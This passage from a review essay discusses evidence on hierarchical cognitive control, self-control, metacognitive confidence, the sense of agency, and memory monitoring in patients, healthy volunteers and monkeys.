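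| Single planning system | No such level exists, so any damage that disturbs her pursuit of her values also disturbs equally difficult plans about other things | Long, unstructured tasks fail first, whether or not they involve her values |

EVR started a business and a new relationship, which is hard to reconcile with a strict hierarchy that has lost its top level. To choose between the other two arrangements, a single planning system and a semi-hierarchy, we need evidence about impersonal planning. Schneider and Koenigs describe several experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage had to plan for someone in a realistic situation. The patients struggled to produce a workable plan for saving money, and when they searched for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer feasible options. This result is expected if there is a single planning system. A semi-hierarchy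 could also explain it if the damage happened to affect two levels, but then these patients wouldn't be evidence that the higher level can fail alone.

### Lost warnings and unstable preferences

Another explanation of EVR's decisions is that he no longer got the feelings that warn people off a bad choice. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay well but lose money in the long run, and keeping an exact tally is too difficult. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid the bad decks and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

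Bechara and Damasio proposed that the ventromedial cortex is critical for emotional responses to what might happen, but not to what has just happened. On this view, EVR could have kept his long-term values, and even described them accurately, but felt no alarm when a plan threatened them. The evidence on emotion is mixed. Patients in one experiment felt little regret after learning that the gamble they had turned down would have paid better. In a later experiment, patients with ventromedial damage felt normal regret, but those with damage further to the side did not. Some patients in the first experiment also had this lateral damage, which may explain the different results.

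Ventromedial damage also disturbs preferences that have little to do with long-term values. Patients are less consistent when they choose between two colours, foods or famous people. They may choose X over Y and Y over Z, but then Z over X. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Any planner has to rank options by present preference, and these patients fail to do so reliably. Someone with this problem will mismanage his career even if people have no separate loop for revising their character. These patients also have trouble imagining the future, which makes the mismanagement worse. They describe future events that are closer to the present than those healthy people describe, and the patients discount delayed rewards more steeply.

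The best evidence that planning and valuation can fail separately comes from Gläscher and colleagues, who in 2012 compared the location of brain damage with test scores in 344 patients. Poor results on the gambling task were associated mainly with ventromedial damage. Poor executive function was associated with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and to the anterior cingulate cortex, on its inner surface. This is close to a double dissociation, and the sample is too large for a few unusual cases to explain it. But the valuation tested here is learning what a deck of cards is worth. The gambling task doesn't measure the ability to revise one's own dispositions, which Proust's third level requires.

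### Intentions that do not come back

The three shoppers may have had a narrower problem with prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Chau and colleagues describe a patient, Z.P., with damage at the frontal pole, the foremost part of the frontal lobe. His general intelligence and his memory for the past were average or better. While he worked on one task, he was supposed to respond whenever a certain cue appeared. He could repeat the instruction accurately, so he had kept the intention, but he failed to act on it when the cue appeared more often than healthy people did.

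A patient like this could appear to have abandoned his values. If he promises to visit his mother every week and never goes, his family may conclude that he no longer cares about her. A reminder would help to show whether he has lost the value or only forgotten the intention, since it can restore a forgotten intention but not a lost value. Manly and colleagues tried something similar in 2002 with the Hotel task, a more realistic version of the Six Elements Test. Patients divided their time better when they heard an occasional sound meant to return their attention to the overall goal. The sound contained no information about what to do, so they must still have had the goal.

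Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave a shorter Hotel task to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. Participants had nine minutes for three sorting jobs, each too long to finish, and were supposed to spend some time on all of them. The score added up how far each job's time was from three minutes. Someone who never left the first job would therefore score

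$$(540-180) + 180 + 180 = 720 \text{ seconds}$$

Healthy people averaged 158 seconds and patients 335. Differences in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) didn't account for the gap.

Smith and colleagues suspected that patients become absorbed in one job and forget the rest, so they also measured how quickly people switched tasks after a long or short run of the same one. Patients were 0.66 seconds slower to switch after 12 trials than after four, while healthy people showed no difference. But across patients, this slowing was almost uncorrelated with the Hotel score (−0.01). The patients who did worst overall also had widely scattered damage. Smith and colleagues conclude that complex tasks may be sensitive to brain damage simply because there are so many ways to fail them. A study of about 30 patients could easily miss a modest correlation, but if a single failed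 mechanism explained the poor scores, the correlation should have been strong.

Sorting hotel bills for nine minutes can go wrong for unrelated reasons, and running a household is more complicated, so a bankruptcy is very weak evidence about which mechanism has failed. The amount of structure in a task also matters. Chau and colleagues report that 18 patients with frontal pole damage did normally on a well-structured planning puzzle but poorly when they had to plan a trip for an imaginary couple within limits of time and cost. The trip was for somebody else, so it did not involve the patients' own long-term values.

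### Layers in the frontal cortex

Researchers have looked for levels of control in the frontal lobes more directly. In *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, Badre and Desrochers (2019) use "hierarchical cognitive control" to mean controlling an immediate action, such as measuring out coffee grounds, while keeping a more abstract goal in mind, such as making coffee.

In 2003, Koechlin and colleagues scanned people doing tasks with three levels of rule. At the lowest, a colour determined which button to press. At the next, the colour determined which task to do, and the task determined the button. At the highest, the meaning of the colour depended on the current block of trials. Vogelsang and D'Esposito (2018) explain in *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* that the lowest level engaged the premotor cortex, toward the back of the frontal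 lobe, and each higher level engaged an area further forward. In a statistical model of the activity, the frontmost area appeared to influence the middle one under the highest-level rule, and the middle area appeared to influence the premotor cortex under the middle-level rule.

Brain scans can't show that one area depends on another, so Badre, Hoffman and colleagues (2009), in *Hierarchical cognitive control deficits following damage to the human frontal lobe*, gave 12 people with frontal damage four tasks of increasing abstraction. If higher levels rely on lower ones, damage to a region for concrete rules should also impair abstract tasks, but damage to a region for abstract rules should spare concrete tasks. The results followed this pattern. Vogelsang and D'Esposito report that patients had a deficit on 62% of tasks overall. The figure rose to 91% if they had a deficit at a lower level,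 but only to 76% if they had one at a higher level.

The difference between 91% and 76% is weaker evidence than it looks. Take a more abstract task $H$ and a more concrete task $L$. The number of patients who fail both is the same whichever task one starts from, so

$$\frac{P(H \mid L)}{P(L \mid H)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(L)} \approx \frac{0.91}{0.76} \approx 1.2$$

If the two percentages cover the same pairs of tasks, they mean only that patients failed the more abstract task about 1.2 times as often as the less abstract one. That would also happen if the abstract task were simply harder. Badre and colleagues partly addressed this by using easier and harder versions of each task, so that neighbouring tasks overlapped in complexity. They could also distinguish two adjacent regions by which level of rule was impaired when each was damaged.

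In 2014, Azuar and colleagues used Koechlin's tasks and found a similar pattern in 26 patients. Damage to the premotor cortex impaired all three levels, damage in the middle impaired the upper two, and damage at the front impaired only the highest. In *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control*, Nee and D'Esposito point out that the higher tasks contained the lower ones. A patient who can't match colours to buttons will fail any task that requires it, whether or not a higher level in his brain relies on a lower one.

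Nee and D'Esposito used magnetic stimulation to disrupt three frontal regions in turn. Disrupting the rear region impaired the most concrete level of control, the middle region the next level, and the front region the most abstract. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, disruption anywhere should mainly have impaired the hardest one. The result is better evidence for distinct levels than the lesion percentages are. But all three levels concern rules for responding to something on a screen, so they could all fit inside the planning level of Proust's model.

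*What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?* (Badre, 2024) reviews revisions to the simple picture in which control runs from the front of the lobe to the back. An analysis of 14,371 imaging studies supports a gradient from concrete to abstract. But the region that influences the others most is in the middle of the outer surface, and it influences the region in front of it as well as those behind. Vogelsang and D'Esposito therefore distinguish a hierarchy of control from a hierarchy of representation. The foremost region holds the most abstract information but isn't at the top of the control hierarchy. Chau and colleagues give it the more specialised role of handling many sources of information at once and reducing them to simpler features that can guide a decision.

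This is a problem for any argument that values belong at the top of the control system because they are abstract. Some researchers, including John Duncan, doubt that this part of the cortex has levels at all and think much of it works as one general system for demanding tasks. Badre finds the evidence for some hierarchy strong, but he also reports that people make partly independent decisions at each level of a rule. In that respect, his hierarchy is closer to Proust's semi-hierarchy than to a strict one.

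Badre and Vaidya propose that the ventromedial cortex, the region EVR lost, belongs to a network that maps out tasks in order to plan what to do, while a second network, which includes the outer frontal cortex, carries out the plan. Experiments have yet to test this division directly. If it is correct, the damage impaired EVR's planning, and he scored well on tests because the network that carries out tasks set by someone else still worked.

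### Self-control that starts from below

Koi (2026) argues in *Attention and self-control* that it is misleading to think of self-control as imposed from above, because it begins with something involuntary. People tend to think of it that way, which is partly why failures like EVR's suggest a missing controller. Before someone can control herself, she has to register a conflict between her commitment and what she is inclined to do. Koi attributes this to the anterior cingulate cortex working with a brain circuit that draws attention to things such as a loud bang. A person can't decide to detect a conflict at a given moment. She can only make detection more likely in advance, for example by leaving a note about her diet on the freezer door.

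On Koi's account, some apparent failures of top-down control are failures to detect a conflict. EVR might have been able to restrain himself but never noticed a reason to. That would explain his intact test scores, because test instructions tell people what to resist. The account still requires long-term commitments, since there is no conflict unless something represents both sides. But a planning loop could store the commitment "don't risk the family's savings" as easily as a separate loop for values could.

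Koi's main opponent is Chandra Sripada, who uses the term self-control only for skilled, effortful suppression of brief impulses while the temptation is present. His definition gives self-control a single mechanism but excludes some effective strategies. In Walter Mischel's experiments, young children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait and get two. Some of the most successful children sang, played or fell asleep, and so had few impulses left to suppress.

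In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez (2021) uses the same experiments to argue that self-control is a skill. Children who thought about how chewy and sweet the marshmallow was waited less than five minutes on average, while those who imagined it as a picture waited 17 minutes. A person therefore has to choose a strategy, watch how it is working and change it if necessary. Bermúdez gives the example of Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare Burgundy on sale. He imagines opening his new front door, then looks away at his shopping list, and finally phones his husband, who tells him not to buy it.

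Bermúdez explains this with levels of intention much like Pacherie's. Tom has a general intention to save and, below it, specific intentions about where to direct his attention. Saving for a house is a plan, so the model doesn't require a further level for values, even though Tom is acting on his own mind as Proust describes.

Bermúdez also concludes that people who become expert at self-control use it less, because they learn to prevent temptations from arising. An expert version of Tom would foresee the temptation and stay out of the wine section. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble imagining future events, so some of them might resist a bottle in front of them as well as anyone but keep walking into the wine section. They would mismanage their lives through poor foresight, and a reminder before each shopping trip should help. A patient who foresaw the temptation and planned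 well for other people, but still made no attempt to change his own habits, would be much closer to a case of lost valuation control.

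## Confidence and the sense of agency compared in one task

Psychologists usually use simple tasks to study how people monitor themselves. For example, a participant decides which of two circles contains more dots, then says how confident she is. Her confidence is a very small self-model because it represents how likely she is to have got this one answer right, which the experimenter can check. It may come from the process that made the decision or from another process that evaluates the decision. The same two possibilities exist for judgements of agency, such as "I controlled that movement". In one experiment, participants made both kinds of judgement while watching the same virtual hand.

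### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, express the difference in equations. Suppose the truth $d$ is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, as when a pattern drifts right or left. The participant receives a signal $x$, which is $d$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. She chooses "+1" if the signal is positive and "−1" otherwise. In a first-order model, her confidence depends on this same signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the truth is +1 is

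$$P(d=+1\mid x)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}+e^{-(x+1)^2/2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

A signal of 1 therefore gives a confidence of $1/(1+0.135)\approx 0.88$ in "+1". Her confidence in her choice can never fall below 0.5, because she always chooses the option the signal favours. So she can be unsure, but she can't conclude that she is probably wrong. Real people often know that they have pressed the wrong key almost as soon as they press it.

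In a second-order model, the choice depends on one signal and the confidence on another. The two signals are usually correlated, and one may be noisier. The process that computes confidence has no access to the signal behind the choice, but it uses the choice itself and a rough estimate of how reliable such choices are. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as judging somebody else's answer.

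Suppose the noise in the two signals is independent, again with a standard deviation of 1. The participant has chosen "−1", but her confidence signal is 1.

1. The confidence signal favours +1. It is only $e^{-2}\approx 0.135$ times as likely if the truth is −1 as it is if the truth is +1.
2. Her choice favours −1. She chooses "−1" with a probability of 0.841 if the truth is −1, and 0.159 if the truth is +1. These are the chances that Gaussian noise leaves her signal on the correct or the wrong side of zero.
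3. Combining the two gives her confidence in "−1":

$$\frac{0.135\times 0.841}{0.135\times 0.841+1\times 0.159}=\frac{0.114}{0.273}\approx 0.42$$

She now thinks it slightly more likely than not that she made a mistake. Choosing "+1" would have raised her confidence in that answer from 0.88 to about 0.98. With a confidence signal of about 0.83 against her choice, she would think she was equally likely to be right or wrong. With these numbers, she would notice about 57% of her errors and wrongly doubt about 3% of her correct answers.

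A single process can both make a choice and detect that it was wrong, without a second signal of this kind. Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which evidence keeps arriving after the choice. If the participant's first sample is −0.5, she chooses "−1". If the next sample is 1.5, the total is 1, which gives +1 a probability of 0.88 and her own choice only 0.12.

A better way to tell these models apart is to test how making a choice affects confidence. If a single process accumulates all the evidence without loss, the choice adds no new information, but in the second-order model it carries information that the confidence process lacks. Fleming and Daw therefore predict that people who rate their confidence after choosing, instead of before, will be better at telling their correct answers from their errors and less confident overall.

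In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their correct answers from their errors than those who rated it before. They were also less confident, but not significantly. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports that in two experiments, confidence was more accurate when people had information about their own response, and that overall confidence fell in one of them.

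A response that a person starts but never completes may still inform their confidence. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, recorded muscle activity when people started to give a wrong response and corrected it in time. The larger the burst of muscle activity for the wrong response and the longer the correction took, the more confident people were that they had made such a slip.

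These results suggest that people use their own actions as evidence about themselves. The results are weaker evidence for a separate monitoring process, because a single process that loses some of its evidence before the rating would also benefit from information about the choice. Fleming and Daw leave open whether the two signals run in parallel pathways in the brain, one is a noisy copy of the other, or both come from the same neurons at different times. A second-order model therefore describes which information confidence is based on, which is a much weaker claim than that there is a control level with its own target.

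It is also unclear whether people judge themselves and others in the same way. In *Psychophysical dissection of temporal error monitoring* (2025), people's confidence matched their own errors in reproducing a time interval better than it matched another person's errors. But they were better at telling whether the other person's interval was too long or too short than at telling this about their own. The same computation could produce both results if it received different information when people judged themselves and when they judged someone else, but the experiment does not show that it did.

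### A virtual hand in good and bad light

Some psychologists also describe judgements of agency as metacognitive. On the comparator account, these judgements depend on a noisy mismatch signal. A person could either report the signal as it is or allow for its noise, as she would when judging her confidence. Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2022) tested which of the two people do in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*.

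Participants bent and straightened their right index finger out of sight while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement. In the agency task, the virtual hand moved either immediately or after an extra delay of 70, 100 or 200 ms. After each of 480 movements, participants rated how much control they had over the hand, from 1 to 6. In each of the 200 trials of the confidence task, they made two movements, and the virtual hand copied one of them with an extra delay. They said which movement they had felt more control over, then rated their confidence in that answer, also from 1 to 6.

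In both tasks, Constant and colleagues added sensory noise by showing the hand in dim light on half of the trials, which made its timing harder to see without changing the delay. In the confidence task, dim light reduced accuracy by 10 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap between people's confidence in right and wrong answers from 0.58 points to 0.34.

The main analysis of agency included the 40 of 47 participants whose accuracy had fallen in dim light. Their ratings of control fell as the delay grew, by about 2 points over 200 ms in bright light and 1.2 points in dim light. Noise therefore changed the average rating as well as its variability. Participants may have been allowing for the noise in their own perception, or they may have been judging dim trials only against other dim trials.

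Constant and colleagues wrote a model for each possibility. In both, the person compares the delay she perceives, $x$, with a criterion, $c$. A shorter delay counts as control and a longer one as a loss of control. The models differ in how they measure the strength of the evidence:

$$f_{\text{probability}}(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x-c|}{\sigma}\right)\qquad f_{\text{distance}}(x)=|x-c|$$

Here $\sigma$ is the person's estimate of her sensory noise, and $\Phi$ turns the ratio into the probability that she is right. Suppose the criterion is 100 ms, the perceived delay is 200 ms, and the noise is 100 ms in bright light and 200 ms in dim light. The evidence that she lacked control is then 0.84 in bright light and 0.69 in dim light in the probability model, but 100 ms in both in the distance model. The distance model can still produce milder ratings in dim light, because perceived delays vary more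 there and the person stretches her rating scale to cover the wider range. With one plausible setting, 100 ms is 40% of the way to the end of the scale in bright light and 25% in dim light.

The distance model fitted the agency ratings much better, and the probability model fitted the confidence ratings better. The comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A BIC difference of 2 was enough to prefer one model over the other.

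| Ratings | Better model for the pooled data | BIC difference | Participants better fitted by the distance model | By the probability model | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Distance | 2,728 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence | Probability | 1,121 | 13 | 24 | 3 |

Constant and colleagues also generated artificial data from each model, and the fitting procedure identified the correct model at least 97% of the time. They conclude that judgements of agency, unlike confidence judgements, involve no metacognitive computation. They think the metacognitive level is involved only when people judge how sure they are about their agency.

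### What the comparison can support

Constant and colleagues call the probability model "second-order", but Fleming and Daw would call it first-order, because it uses the same signal as the decision.

| What the rating uses | Fleming and Daw's term | Constant and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| The decision signal's distance from a criterion | First-order | First-order |
| The decision signal and an estimate of its noise | First-order | Second-order |
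| A separate signal, the choice, and the reliability of both | Second-order | Not tested |

The probability model fits confidence well, which suggests that confidence takes noise into account. A single process could do this, so the good fit is not evidence that a separate process produces confidence.

In the pooled data, the distance model also fails to reproduce the effect of dim light on agency ratings, which it was meant to explain. Its best version has noise of 160 ms in both bright and dim light, so it stretches the scale equally in both and predicts practically the same ratings. The fits to individual participants may not have this problem. The distance model probably fits better than the probability model mostly because it spaces the ratings evenly along the delay instead of along a probability curve. A model that divided the distance by the estimated noise, but didn't turn the result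 into a probability, would help to separate the two explanations. The modelling was exploratory and not part of the team's preregistered plan.

One of the reviewers' objections, published with the article by Constant and colleagues, was that an estimate of noise need not be about one's own mind, since it could just represent that the room is dark. The team replied with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a thermometer reads 16°C. If a friend says it is 20°C outside, one might average the two pieces of evidence about the weather and settle on 18°C. If she instead says the thermometer reads 2 degrees too low, one also settles on 18°C, but because of information about the accuracy of the first estimate. Constant and colleagues count only the second kind of information as metacognitive. The example clarifies their definition, but their data can't show which kind of information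 people used about the dim screen.

The reviewers also doubted that the ratings measured agency in general. Participants were told to attend to timing, so when asked how much control they had, they may have reported whether they noticed a delay. People can feel in control of effects that come more than a second after the action. Agency also depends on how easily a person selects an action, as Wenke and colleagues found in 2010, and bending one finger leaves little to select. Constant and colleagues accept that their conclusion may not extend to noise in selecting an action. The two tasks also differ in what participants rate, which is a movement in one and an answer in the other. A participant can be right or wrong about which movement had the delay, but she moved her finger every time, so no rating of control is clearly correct.

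In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026), 40 participants used a lever to throw a virtual ball around a pole at a target. They threw twice. On one throw, the computer changed either the angle of the lever on the screen or the path of the ball, without adding a delay. Participants then said which throw they had controlled more and rated their confidence.

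The researchers compared the conditions using the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well people tell the two options apart, and meta-d′ measures, in the same units, how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. The ratio averaged 0.84 for the lever and 0.82 for the ball, so people can judge the accuracy of their decisions about agency whether the distortion is in space or in time.

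Participants who did well with the lever did no better than others with the ball (correlation 0.06). Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously suggest that the two judgements depend on distinct processes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.26 to 0.36, and a ratio calculated from about 200 trials is imprecise, which would hide a real correlation. The experiment didn't collect simple ratings of control, so it doesn't test whether those ratings ignore noise.

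Agency can also raise confidence without making it more accurate. In *Active self-motion control and the role of agency under ambiguity* (2023), people were slightly more confident in judgements about movements they had initiated themselves (3.63 against 3.56), but their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) was unchanged.

If Constant and colleagues are right about the ratings, a person can represent herself as the one in control without any process that assesses how reliable that representation is. This fits the view that the sense of agency belongs to the movement loop. It might also help explain why patients with schizophrenia can be so certain about who is acting. If the judgement does not account for noise, a very noisy mismatch signal will sometimes produce an extreme judgement that the patient has no reason to distrust.

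### Good performance, poor confidence

If confidence has its own process, brain damage should sometimes impair that process and leave decisions intact. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, 11 with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants chose the circle with more dots. In the other, they studied 50 words and then picked the word they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They rated their confidence after every choice.

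The computer adjusted the number of dots so that everyone was right about 65% of the time. The groups also did about equally well on the memory task and had similar average confidence. But the frontal patients' confidence was much worse at distinguishing their right answers about dots from their wrong ones.

| Group | Correct, dots | Meta-d′/d′, dots | Meta-d′/d′, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal damage | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
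| Temporal damage | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

This result is better evidence that self-assessment can fail on its own than the history of a patient like EVR, because the decision and the self-assessment concern the same stimulus a few seconds apart. It also counts against the idea of a single self-monitoring level above everything else, since damage to such a level should have affected confidence about memory too. The brain may instead have several monitors, each for a particular ability.

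However, seven patients is a small group, their damage extended into neighbouring areas, and the difference from the temporal patients was only borderline significant. The study also found the dissociation in only one direction, so judging one's own perception may be harder than judging one's own memory. Fleming and colleagues think this is unlikely because the two tasks had similar demands.

A low ratio also has more than one possible cause. In Fleming and Daw's model, confidence becomes less accurate if its signal gets noisier. Even without extra noise, it becomes less accurate if its signal is more closely correlated with the signal behind the choice, because the two are then more likely to be wrong together.

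### Disrupting the frontal lobes

Magnetic stimulation can disrupt part of the brain for some minutes in a healthy person, which avoids the problem of scattered damage. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied it to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. People then identified briefly flashed shapes as accurately as before, but their ratings of how clearly they had seen the shapes matched their accuracy less well. This result became influential evidence that the region has a causal role in self-assessment.

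Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, failed twice to replicate the original result. In the original experiment, stimulation lowered the difference between meta-d′ and d′ by about 0.4 relative to a sham treatment. In their first attempt, with 90 volunteers in five groups, the difference rose by 0.06 relative to stimulation of the top of the head.

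In the second attempt, each volunteer whose score changed by more than 0.4 after frontal stimulation came back for stimulation of the control site. Of the 17 people with usable data, three got worse by that much and four got better. Nobody got worse after frontal stimulation and stayed the same after control stimulation. The combined data from both attempts were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had an effect like the original one.

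Bor and colleagues suspect that the original result came from unreliable data. If someone gives nearly the same rating every time, the formula for meta-d′ can produce wildly inaccurate values. They excluded 27 of their 90 volunteers for such extreme response rates, and by the same standard they would have excluded 13 of the original 20. When they put the excluded people back in, they got a significant result, but it came more from an improvement in the control group than from a decline after frontal stimulation. Some of the original team criticised the replication, and *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) defended it. The replication doesn't rule out an effect, because the stimulation may have been too weak.

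Later results are mixed. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020) reported that stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex made confidence less accurate when people judged which way a face was turned, but not when they judged its emotion. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, found that electrical stimulation closer to the midline made people less confident without changing their accuracy or speed. This is a different effect, because people can become less confident in every answer and still be just as good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022), registering a plan for another test in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, called the causal evidence inconsistent, and that still seems fair.

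Some of the inconsistency may come from differences in which brain area was stimulated. In *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information* (2021), stimulating the frontal pole changed people's confidence, but stimulating a dorsolateral area did not. This fits the findings of Fleming and colleagues, whose patients had damage at the front of the brain.

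### Does poor confidence reveal a second system?

Even a reliable dissociation would not settle whether decisions and confidence come from separate systems. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) describes a single artificial neural network that produces both. Adding noise to its first layer made its decisions worse but its confidence higher, as stimulation of the visual cortex had done in people. Adding noise to its second-to-last layer harmed confidence more than decisions, similar to what Rounis and colleagues reported. So damage to a late stage of a single process can look like damage to a separate monitoring system.

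Another argument for two systems is that confidence often contains less information than the decision it is about, which researchers have attributed to extra noise in a separate metacognitive system. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, suspected that confidence is noisier only because it requires a finer judgement. A person can say which square has more dots by knowing only which side the evidence favours, but to report high confidence she has to know whether the evidence is strong enough.

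They therefore made some ordinary decisions equally demanding. In one condition, a correct "left" earned 3 points and a correct "right" only 1. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is "right", a person who wants to maximise her points should choose it only when

$$p\times 1>(1-p)\times 3,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.75$$

In the confidence condition, "high confidence" also meant a probability above 75%, so both judgements required the same threshold. In other conditions, a cue told people that one side was three times as likely to be correct. Across 319 participants, confidence was about as noisy as the decisions with unequal rewards or probabilities. This removes a reason to believe in a separate system, but it doesn't show there is only one, since two systems could be equally noisy.

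A control level would also have to use the confidence it computes. In the main experiment of *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism*, people judged their chances of success before deciding whether to attempt a perceptual task. Stimulating the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex changed these judgements, and people went on to attempt decisions that they got wrong. Their self-assessment evidently guided their behaviour. But they could have used it like any other fact about the task, simply to help them succeed, so the experiment gives no evidence that the self-assessment had a target of its own.

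## Animals that decline difficult trials

A person who rates her confidence from 1 to 6 has the idea of being sure or unsure. A monkey probably doesn't, but its behaviour can still show whether it keeps track of what it remembers. If it can keep track without any idea that it has a memory, then self-monitoring doesn't require a rich self-model, and signs of self-monitoring in people are weak evidence that they are using one.

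### Taking the test or skipping it

*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes the usual method, the opt-out test. An animal can take a memory test, which earns a fairly large reward for a correct answer, or skip it for a small guaranteed reward. An animal that can tell whether it remembers should take the easy tests and skip the hard ones. According to Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, rhesus monkeys and dolphins do this, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons are unable or unwilling to.

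Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, gave two rhesus monkeys a memory test that they could sometimes decline. Each monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, was tested on picking it out from several others. On two-thirds of the trials, it could take the test or decline it for a less attractive food. On the other third, it had to take the test. The monkey chose before the test pictures appeared, so it could not have declined because those pictures looked difficult.

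The forced tests provide the comparison. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four. On forced tests it will score

$$0.6+0.4\times 0.25=0.70$$

If it skips tests at random, it will also score 70% on the tests it takes. But if it takes every test when it remembers and skips half of those when it has forgotten, it will score

$$\frac{0.6+0.2\times 0.25}{0.8}\approx 0.81$$

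A higher score on chosen tests suggests that the monkey's choices depend on its memory. Hampton's monkeys tended to avoid tests when their memory was poor. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that the monkeys were less accurate and declined more tests after longer delays, but still did well on long-delay tests when they had the option to decline.

The monkeys' good scores after long delays are better evidence that they consulted their memory than the increase in declined tests. A monkey could learn to skip tests after a long wait without consulting its memory, but this rule would not help it pick out the long-delay trials on which it happened to remember. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys were also more accurate when they could decline, and that this carried over to three new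 conditions. In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025), another six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during a test.

The monkeys might still have relied on a cue other than memory, such as their own hesitation. Hampton later proposed seven rules for deciding whether an animal's behaviour is metacognitive. Four concern the task: the animal must make a response the experimenter can score, its accuracy must vary, it must have a second response that regulates the first, and using the second must improve its results. The other three exclude explanations based on the attraction of the displayed stimuli, cues in the environment, and the animal's own visible behaviour.

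### Betting on a memory

Some experiments let the animal judge its answer afterwards by betting on it. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, trained two monkeys to do this and then temporarily disabled parts of their frontal lobes. The monkeys saw four pictures, one at a time, for 0.7 seconds each. A few seconds later they saw one picture beside a symbol meaning "not seen", and had to move a joystick toward the picture if it was one of the four, or toward the symbol if it was not. Then they bet high or low. A high bet earned the most after a correct answer, but after an error it earned nothing and led to a 10-second wait. A low bet always earned something. The monkeys took five months to learn the betting task.

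Miyamoto and colleagues measured the quality of the bets with the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between answering correctly and betting high. Write $C_H$ and $C_L$ for the number of correct answers with high and low bets, and $W_H$ and $W_L$ for the wrong ones. Then

$$\varphi=\frac{C_HW_L-C_LW_H}{\sqrt{(C_H+C_L)(W_H+W_L)(C_H+W_H)(C_L+W_L)}}$$

Suppose a monkey gets 45 of 60 trials right and bets high on 30 of those and on 5 of its 15 errors. Its phi is 0.29, whereas random betting would give about 0. The real monkeys scored reliably above 0. They answered about as quickly before high bets as before low bets, so they probably weren't basing their bets on how long they took to answer.

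In brain scans, two frontal areas were more active before high bets than low ones. The one further forward, in area 9, was involved when the monkeys recognised one of the first three pictures, and the one further back, in area 6, when they recognised the last. Miyamoto and colleagues then injected each with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and compared the monkeys' performance before and after.

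| Injection | Sessions | Bets on the first three pictures | Bets on the last picture | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscimol, forward area | 9 | Worse (p = 0.001) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Muscimol, rear area | 9 | No significant change | Worse (p = 0.046) | No significant change |
| Salt water, either area | 8 each | No significant change | No significant change | Not reported here |

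This is a double dissociation between two monitors, one for older memories and one for the most recent. It fits the finding that frontal damage in people impaired confidence about dots but not about words, and it is further evidence against a single monitor for everything. The results also show that monitoring can be impaired while memory is intact, but they don't show the reverse, which would be a monkey that had lost its memory, knew it, and bet low every time.

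The sample is also small. A session usually had about 60 trials before the injection and 60 after. Half of each set showed a picture from the list, so if each position came up equally often, only seven or eight trials per set tested the last picture. Across the two animals, nine sessions would provide fewer than 70 such trials after the injection. A modest loss of recognition could easily go unnoticed in so few trials, although the effect on bets about older memories is fairly strong.

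### Neurons that carry both choice and confidence

In 2009 Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen recorded neurons in the parietal cortex while monkeys judged which way a pattern of dots was moving. On some trials, the monkeys could decline to judge and take a small but certain reward instead. The neurons involved in the decision also carried information about confidence, which suggests that a single process can produce both the decision and the confidence in it.

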